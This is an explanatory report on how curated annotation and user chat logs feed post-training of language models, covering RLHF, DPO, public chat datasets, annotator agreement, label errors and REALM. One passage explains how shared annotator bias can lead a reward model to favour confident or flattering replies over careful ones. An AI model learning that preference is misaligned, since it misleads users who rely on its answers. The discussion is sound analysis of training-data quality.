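# Curated human annotation and raw user interaction logs as training data for frontier AI models

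## What are the two kinds of data, and where do they enter training?

Large language models are programs that learn from examples to continue a text. To build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companies train these models further on examples of good and bad replies. Developers have two human sources for those examples. They can pay people to make them or draw on users' past conversations with the assistants.

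Curated annotation is training data that crowd workers, or experts such as physicians and programmers, write, grade or check because a developer pays and instructs them to. An interaction log is the stored record of a user's exchange with a deployed model, including the prompts and replies, follow-up messages, any ratings, and actions such as copying an answer. Annotators know they are producing training data, while users mostly want to get something done and produce the data as a by-product.

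Both kinds of data matter mainly after pretraining, the first stage, in which developers train a model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). A pretrained model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because web pages contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant or agent.

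### One question, two routes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How do I get red wine out of a rug?" The chatbot recommends an oxygen bleach, which can damage wool. The rug is wool, but the user did not say so.

For curated data, the developer removes any personal details from the question and gives it to a contractor. The contractor may write a demonstration, which is a full example answer for a model to imitate, or may read two answers from a model and mark the better one, which makes a preference pair. An expert might instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers to this question, such as whether the answer includes a question about the fibre and advice to test a hidden corner first. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion) can then check any number of answers against the rubric.

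The other route uses the user's reply instead of a contractor's judgment. The user writes back, "It's wool, and the box says not for wool." The log now contains a question, a flawed answer and a remark that identifies the flaw. A developer can have a model use the remark to rewrite the answer, then pair the rewrite with the original. This produces a preference pair in the same format as the contractor's, and the training algorithm treats the two alike. But the user knew more about the rug than the contractor, who had only the text of the question. If the user had instead ruined the rug and said nothing, the exchange would have looked like a success in the log.

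### From comparisons to training

A preference pair records only which answer won. The usual way to turn wins into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and it gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

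The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. A reward model learns to produce these scores. Training adjusts it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. The developer then has the assistant generate answers, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

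The formula gives each answer one score for everyone. With the same prompt, if the owner of a nylon rug likes the suggestion to use bleach and the owner of a wool rug does not, their disagreement enters training as noise.

Fitting a good reward model is hard, and a bad one spoils the training that depends on it; the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason for doing without one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how. For any reward function, mathematics already supplied a formula for the best assistant under the drift penalty. They turned it round, so that the assistant's own probabilities yield the reward:

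$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The assistant can then be trained directly on preference pairs.

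Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, with larger adjustments when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments, DPO matched or beat the older method on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

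DPO suits chat logs because it needs only pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It works best when those answers come from the reference model, but a log contains answers from whichever model was serving users at the time. Answers from a model other than the one in training are off-policy data. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers, which narrows the mismatch.

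### InstructGPT mixed the two sources

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard early example of curated annotation, but most of its prompts came from users. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the annotation. At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3. Once an early InstructGPT was running on the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's API customers try out models, most of the prompts came from those customers. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out traffic from customers' finished products, took at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal information.

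Ouyang and colleagues made three datasets from this material. For the first, contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For the second, they ranked four to nine answers to each of another set of 33,000 prompts, producing 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. The third had 31,000 prompts, all from API users, and no human labels; the model answered the prompts and the reward model scored the answers. For evaluation, contractors also filled in something close to a rubric, with an overall score from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no items such as whether the answer made things up or gave harmful advice.

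The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Another comparison is more relevant to the value of user data. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to those versions 78% and 79% of the time. Academic datasets favour classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because the answers and the training method also differed. However, a version trained on the demonstrations alone also did slightly better than both, so reinforcement learning cannot fully explain the result.

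Contractors, not users, judged the model's outputs, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They had to guess what the writer of each prompt had meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong.

### The public collections

OpenAI had customers whose prompts it could use. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, observes that commercial logs remain largely closed to outsiders. Most open research uses three public collections.

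| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 94,000 in a widely used version | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785; about 4.7 million in a later release |
| Source | browser extension for sharing chats | free comparison website, April to August 2023 | free chatbots, April 2023 to May 2024; later release to July 2025 |
| Models that answered | ChatGPT | 25 models, nearly half the chats with Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) in the first release |
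| Users | people who chose to publish a chat | 210,479 IP addresses | 204,736 IP addresses in the first release |
| English share of turns | 92% | 78% | 53% |

ShareGPT grew out of an open-source Chrome extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) describes versions with 52,000 and 92,000 conversations, retrieved in April and June 2023. Users chose which conversations to share, so dull or failed ones are probably rare.

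LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations from a website where users could talk to one model or compare two side by side. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 490,712 conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default, and 7,304 with GPT-4. Users could vote for the better answer, but the released dataset has no preference labels. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) classes these chats as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. Some clusters of prompts follow a single template, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted them.

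For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone could use OpenAI's models there for free, without an account, if they agreed to the collection and release of their chats. The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%). Ai2, the research institute that hosts the data, warns that the site attracts mainly developers and IT workers, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid elsewhere. Over 10% of user messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity filters, mostly for sexual content.

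Newer material is more limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyses ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations that covers five assistants up to October 2025. Of ShareChat's 129,584 conversations, 94,086 come from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude.

### How private logs differ

The two kinds of data differ most obviously in scale. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, users take less than five minutes to send 7.8 million messages, the number of turns in the larger WildChat release. ChatGPT has grown since, and in December 2026 the Chinese news site DoNews published *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report of more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

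Private logs also hold more about each exchange. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The exports included the name of the model that wrote each reply, a list of answers the user had rated, and uploaded files. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), compared with 1.7 in the larger WildChat release. Part of the gap comes from recruitment, since donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, but a sample of WildChat users who met the same conditions still averaged only 2.6. WildChat's users also knew that strangers would read their chats, which may have changed what they typed.

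WildChat's users also differ from those of a commercial assistant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private 2024 logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, programming accounted for 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, while creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's mix of tasks most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat's later months also contain many identical templates for tasks such as translation, evidently from people using the free chatbot as a programming interface, and Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all data from September 2024 on. Copilot is an unusual basis for comparison because it is part of a search engine, and simple look-ups made up about half or more of its traffic. Still, a training method that works on WildChat has been shown to work on conversations with unusually proficient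 users, many of them talking to GPT-3.5, so a company with a billion users has reason to test it again on its own logs.

### Prompts, answers and feedback

"Training on user chats" can mean three things. The most modest is using the log as a supply of prompts. The developer keeps a user's question, discards the reply and gets a new answer elsewhere, so users determine which prompts the model trains on but someone else decides what a good answer is. InstructGPT used 31,000 unlabelled prompts this way. Zheng and colleagues argued that their collection, many of whose replies came from Vicuna, is valuable because anyone can regenerate the answers with a better model. Feuer and Hegde's *WildChat-50M* did so on a large scale, extending WildChat with responses from over 50 open-weight models.

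A developer can also keep the replies and train a model to imitate them, which is called distillation when another model wrote them. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. They computed the training loss only on the chatbot's replies, so the user's words served as context. Zhao and colleagues did the same with WildChat and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their model scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of test questions graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.26 for Meta's chat version and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. These scores are weak evidence about the value of users' judgement, because the replies came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had shaped those models with contractors' labels, so imitating ChatGPT's logs is partly an indirect way of using curated annotation.

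Zheng and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained one copy of Llama 2 on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by user votes. The first scored 6.03 on MT-bench and the second 5.86. Voting can only select the best of what a weak model wrote, which limits the quality of the upvoted answers. But the upvoted set also contained little more than half as much text, so answer quality may not account for the whole gap.

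Of the uses of interaction logs, feedback is the one that brings the user's own judgement into training. It may be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, such as a correction or a repeated request. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used follow-up messages from WildChat as feedback. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, they first replaced ChatGPT's replies with reconstructions by a Llama model. They then had a model revise each reply in response to the user's follow-up, and trained on the pair with DPO. Complaints about ChatGPT's answers were therefore applied to Llama's answers, which may not have had the same faults. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. This removes some of the mismatches, but it also discards a user's correction whenever the reward model scores the resulting rewrite lower.

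## How reliable are the labels people are paid to give?

Most prompts have no answer key, so developers cannot check annotators' labels against one. Instead, they give the same item to two or more people and count how often the labels match. Most projects publish this agreement rate, but it is only a proxy for accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake.

### Agreement rates, 2022 to 2026

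InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no test and produced no training data, agreed somewhat more often, at 77.3%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also from 2022, reports a lower figure of about 63%, but this is agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, not among the workers themselves. Anthropic had selected its workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels.

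Percentages are hard to compare across tasks, since people agree by luck more often when there are few options or when one option is far more common than the rest. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if they chose each side of a comparison equally often.

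Experts comparing AI output in 2026 do no better on this scale. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8%. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of models' social intelligence, had three annotators choose among four labels. The paper presents their 39% rate of unanimous agreement as a high level of consistency, compared with 6% for random guessing. These figures imply that any two annotators agreed on about 57% of items, a kappa of roughly 0.42. A research report takes far longer to judge than a typical InstructGPT answer, so kappa could have stayed flat because better annotators were judging harder material.

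Agreement depends more on what people judge than on the year. The experts who compared research reports reached a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 examples of emotional support on three qualities, and their kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe" but 0.40 for "Endorse", with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. People agree much more on narrow, well-defined labels. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three specialists labelled 25 records of AI agents doing research and agreed 92.6% of the time.

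### Physicians grading health answers

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, in which physicians decide whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. This is not clearly better than InstructGPT's 27%, because they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree on only 35%. Corrected for chance, their agreement is roughly 0.36, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

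Few of the splits came from unusually strict or lenient graders. The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians grading the same Chinese-language answers, describes similar replies that were broadly plausible but omitted a medication limit, a follow-up plan or the threshold for an emergency.

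Missing information made splits more common. A separate panel of physicians had tagged many of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medical question itself was unsettled. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer should admit doubt, but they have trouble when they must guess the patient's circumstances. The patient could often supply those facts, just as the rug's owner knew it was wool. But the uncertainty tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas found no feature that accounts for most of the rest.

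### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate implies a level of accuracy if three assumptions hold: each pair has one right answer, every rater is right with the same probability $a$ on every pair, and raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

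If two raters agree 73% of the time, each is right with probability $a$ of about 84%. An accuracy of 16% would give the same agreement rate, because two raters who are usually wrong agree just as often. A majority of three is right with probability $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$, or about 93%. Three labels cost three times as much as one, but a developer can get the same verdicts with an average of 2.27 labels per item by buying the third only when the first two differ. Five raters would reach 97%, so each further vote adds less accuracy.

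Real raters break these assumptions, and the agreement rate does not reveal how. Each situation in the table below produces 73% agreement.

| Situation | One rater is right | A majority of three is right | Limit with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs are equally hard and errors are independent | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| One pair in ten misleads everyone; errors on the rest are independent | 73% | 82% | 90% |
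| 46% of pairs are obvious; raters toss a coin on the others | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Extra votes are worth buying in the first situation but add nothing in the last. The HealthBench physicians agreed on clear cases and divided over borderline ones, which suggests that close calls cause much of the disagreement in practice. A developer should therefore expect less than 93% from a majority of three.

The same ambiguity affects how researchers interpret a trained model's score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Its own model reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. That follows if the experts were guessing whenever they disagreed. If they were making independent mistakes instead, each was right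 about 83% of the time, and a perfect judge would match a single expert's label that often, which would put the model about 17 points below the upper bound rather than 6.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose that a share $p$ of well-informed people prefer the first of two answers, and that each label has a probability $e$ of flipping to the wrong side. The share of labels favouring the first answer is then

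$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

With a flip rate of 16%, an answer that people truly prefer 80% of the time is preferred in about 70% of the labels. A reward model fitted to those labels still ranks the two answers correctly, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.87. The developer can compensate by collecting more labels. At this flip rate, it takes a little over twice as many to measure a near-even preference as precisely as with no flips. The signal vanishes only at a flip rate of 50%, and above that the ranking reverses.

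This result holds only if label flips are unrelated to the content of the answers. For the question about the wine stain, one reply might confidently recommend bleach while another first asks what the rug is made of. Contractors who do not consider that the rug could be wool may prefer the confident reply. If this flips 70% of the labels on the pair, a true preference of 80% for the careful reply appears as 38%. Hiring more contractors with the same blind spot makes the estimate more precise but does not move it closer to 80%. A reward model trained on these labels may also learn to favor confident replies over careful ones on other prompts. A shared liking for flattering answers has the same effect.

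Agreement statistics do not detect a bias that annotators share, because the bias can lead them to agree on the wrong label. A project can therefore report a high kappa and still produce misleading labels.

### Where the errors come from

Vague instructions cause some of the disagreement. An annotator asked which answer is "better" has to weigh helpfulness against risk. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. When they were asked about the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. By the arithmetic above, that corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 74% to 81% and 79%. With separate labels, the developer decides openly during training how to trade one quality against the other, instead of leaving that decision to each worker.

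Speed and fatigue can also make labels less reliable. People paid by the task earn more per hour by working faster, and checking a long answer properly can take longer than the pay justifies. In one survey of data workers, more than half of those who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Few experiments measure how much tired or hurried annotators depart from their own considered judgement, since that requires showing the same item to the same person twice, which HealthBench did not do. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

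Many tasks also require knowledge that the annotator lacks. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses, with about five scores per response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, an individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the workers' average. The researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suspected that the workers had too little time or domain knowledge. Some of o3's lead may come from more consistent scoring rather than better judgement, but a single crowdworker's score is a weak training signal in either case.

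In other disagreements, no annotator is wrong. The research-report experts agreed least about the arts and daily life, where people legitimately want different things. A majority vote on such questions trains the model on the larger group's taste and discards the minority view as if it were a mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend that benchmarks keep the full spread of labels, so that an answer matching a minority of physicians does not count as simply wrong. Training data could keep the same information, although the standard Bradley-Terry reward model has only one score per answer to represent it.

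### Annotators who use AI

A newer problem is that annotators can ask a chatbot to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two interviewees said that companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one contractor admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a firm that supplies such workers, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

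Reviewers rely mostly on their own judgement to catch contractors who use AI. The guidelines prohibit AI-detection software because it is unreliable, and they bar reviewers from using AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors what gave them away. Cox's reporting does not establish how common the practice is, because it draws on only a handful of interviews and the dismissals don't include people who avoided detection.

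AI use particularly undermines the usual quality checks. If three annotators paste the same pair into the same chatbot, and the chatbot is right 84% of the time, their labels may agree every time and still be right only 84% of the time. The agreement rate rises even though the developer has paid for three opinions and received only one. Training on these labels also distils whichever model the annotators used, although the labels were sold as human judgement. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described cruder behaviour: choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst one.

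### Errors in expert-written questions

Experts write training material as well as grade it, and audits have found many mistakes in what they write. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the leading models of the time. It is a test, not a training set, but training data is often made the same way, with one specialist writing a question and reference answer and others reviewing them.

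In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own literature-search agent and independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). They found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify its accuracy. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, then ran its own check on biology, chemistry and health questions. It reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

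The way the exam's creators selected questions probably increased the share with wrong answers. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer, and a model fails any question whose official answer is wrong unless it makes the same mistake. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 questions, the filter removes 76 of the 95 sound ones and keeps all 5 faulty ones, so faulty questions make up 21% of what remains. Any developer who collects training problems by looking for ones its model gets wrong faces the same effect.

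*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted the question up to eight times, and a second set of experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. When a flawed question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and another expert chose between or combined them. This process repaired 1,143 questions, and the other 689 remain in doubt. Not all of the 73% that failed to pass unchanged had incorrect answers, because reviewers also held back questions for ambiguous wording, missing conditions or bad notation, and set aside subjects in which nobody could settle the answer objectively.

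Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Some of this gain may be circular, since the reviewers used models' attempts to help decide which items to fix. Even so, a faulty answer key accounted for much of what looked like model failure. A faulty key does more damage in training than a careless vote, because reinforcement learning that rewards the official answer penalises the correct one at every attempt, a flip rate of 100% on that question.

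### Remedies and their limits

The cheapest safeguard is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the developer hides among the ordinary work. On two-way choices, twenty gold questions separate honest work from guessing fairly well. With a pass mark of 15, about 2% of pure guessers pass, as do 91% of annotators who are right 84% of the time. Gold questions work less well on the errors described above, because they need indisputable answers and so tend to test easy cases, while disagreement concentrates on borderline ones. An annotator who uses a chatbot will usually pass. If the gold answers are wrong about as often as those in Humanity's Last Exam, developers will also dismiss annotators for correct answers.

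Rubrics replace one broad judgement with several narrow ones. They can also correct a shared bias if somebody notices it. For example, a criterion requiring the answer to ask about the rug's fibre overrides the contractors' preference for confident answers. But the HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases even though they were using rubrics. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so rewriting the criteria can probably remove only a small part of the disagreement.

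Repeated labels raise accuracy as shown in the table, but a simple majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. If the developer knew each annotator's accuracy $a$, and errors were independent, the best weight for a vote on a two-way choice would be $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. An annotator who is right 95% of the time would then outvote four who are each right 65% of the time.

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating each annotator's accuracy without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, usually the majority vote, and compares each annotator's labels with them to build a table of that person's error rates, such as how often they call a harmless comment toxic. It then uses the tables to recalculate the answers, giving more weight to the reliable annotators, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Because the tables record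 the direction of each person's errors, the method can correct for individual bias as well as random mistakes. However, it needs several labels per item, and because it starts from the consensus, it gives less weight to the few annotators who are right when the consensus is mostly wrong.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, demonstrated that failure with simulated annotators. Three annotators each labelled every question in a set of four-option science questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. A model trained on the raw labels scored 44.9%. Majority voting lowered the score to 43.0%, and Dawid-Skene estimation lowered it to 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

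Their own method, REALM, skips the separate step of combining votes and estimates each annotator's skill while the model trains. It assumes that annotator $i$ either gives the answer the model would give or guesses among the $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label} = y) = s_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1 - s_i}{K}$$

Training adjusts the unknown skill $s_i$ and the model together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. When someone's labels keep contradicting patterns that hold across the rest of the data, the easiest way to account for them is to lower that person's $s_i$, which reduces the labels' influence on the model. With two options, the formula is the same as the flip-rate formula above, with $s_i = 1 - 2e$. Because the model connects items to one another, REALM works even when each item has only one label, whereas voting and Dawid-Skene need several labels per item to combine.

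Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three collections of real crowd labels, covering personal attacks, toxic comments and the tone of film reviews. It beat the strongest alternative in all 12 configurations, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The advantage averaged 4.2 points with one label per item and 1.6 when every item kept all its labels. In the best case, accuracy at spotting personal attacks rose from 84.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on correct labels. These pools were unusually favourable because the researchers had built them from only the most and least accurate workers.

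With simulated errors, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. The largest gains came on a two-option task, where an annotator who is right 10% of the time is reliably wrong and ordinary training fell far below chance. Some simulations gave annotators fixed, predictable errors, but each annotator had a separate pattern. No simulation tested a bias shared by all annotators, and REALM has no obvious way to detect one, since annotators who agree with each other keep high skill estimates.

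REALM has other limits that matter for chatbot training. It needs a fixed list of possible labels, so it cannot be used on demonstrations or other free text. It also estimates annotators' skill poorly when there are only two options, as in a preference pair. On the two-option task, it assigned a skill of 0.28 to an annotator who was right 90% of the time. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of current assistants.

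The method also depends on annotators differing in quality. On a fourth collection, labelled by trained raters of similar ability, REALM's results were within half a point of ordinary training. The HealthBench physicians are a similar case, since their identities explained so little of the variation in their labels. A company that has already screened its experts can therefore expect to gain little by weighting their votes, and has more reason to spend the money on providing the missing context.

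## What information does a chat transcript contain?

A chat often contains context that annotators lack, because the person asking knows the circumstances. Suppose that in the wine stain exchange, after the user objected that the bleach was not for wool, the chatbot suggested cold water and white vinegar, and the user left. The log would then contain four messages, with no reply to the last one.

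The user's first message shows that somebody wanted to know this and how they phrased the question. The second adds a fact about the rug and a judgement of the first answer. The chatbot's replies contain little new information for its developer, who can generate as many similar ones as needed by asking the same model the same question. The developer still has to keep the original replies, because "the box says not for wool" makes no sense without the suggestion that prompted it. The user's silence afterwards could mean that the vinegar worked, that it failed, or that the user took the rug to a cleaner.

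### The assistant's half

The replies are more useful to a developer that trains a different model on them, and this practice, called distillation, explains much of the early success of chat logs. The best-known example is Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. The Vicuna Team had GPT-4 grade its answers to 80 questions, and its total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 also rated Vicuna above Alpaca, another chatbot built on LLaMA, on more than 90% of the questions. The team called this evaluation "non-scientific" and said that Vicuna was poor at mathematics and reasoning.

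Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples in which an older OpenAI model wrote both the requests and the answers. Vicuna had requests from real people and a better model to imitate, so comparing it with Alpaca cannot show how much each advantage helped.

Two months later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples and no chat logs. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and DaVinci003's, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them a style and format for talking to users. If so, Vicuna probably got its style from ChatGPT and most of its knowledge from LLaMA,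 and it could have learned that style from far fewer conversations. But Vicuna had only 13 billion parameters and was rated by a different judge, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

Internet users wrote 750 of LIMA's 1,000 examples, which Zhou and colleagues selected from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the remaining 50 from a collection of academic tasks. They used only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, so users had already graded those answers by voting.

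In further tests with a smaller LLaMA, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the model's average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on wikiHow's uniform how-to titles, and adding examples without adding variety brought sharply diminishing returns. A chat log can supply the variety, but the quality of its answers depends on which model wrote them.

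*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, measured what the WildChat chat log adds to a large mixture of other data. It compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the full mixture with one trained on the same mixture without WildChat.

| Test | Full mixture | Without WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests, graded by a model) | 12.4 | 7.5 |
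| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 |

The fall in the average is small but probably real, since five runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 59.8 and 60.1. The largest drop was on open-ended requests, the kind that WildChat's users make, while safety improved slightly. The researchers attribute WildChat's benefit to the diversity of real-world data. However, they had kept only the WildChat replies from the best models, so removing WildChat also removed good answers to imitate.

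Later projects keep users' requests and replace the replies. Feuer and Hegde had open models answer WildChat's prompts again and built a training mixture from the results, which beat Tülu 3's mixture with 40% as many examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe that adds more WildChat prompts and replaces the old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. In both projects, the requests stayed useful after the replies had become outdated, but neither project measured how much the requests themselves contribute. To measure that, researchers would need to have one model answer both users' and contractors' prompts, then train a separate model on each set.

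Developers can also train a model on the user's half of a transcript alone. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reverses Vicuna's method by training a model to write the user's messages, so that developers can use simulated users when building assistants.

### What the requests add

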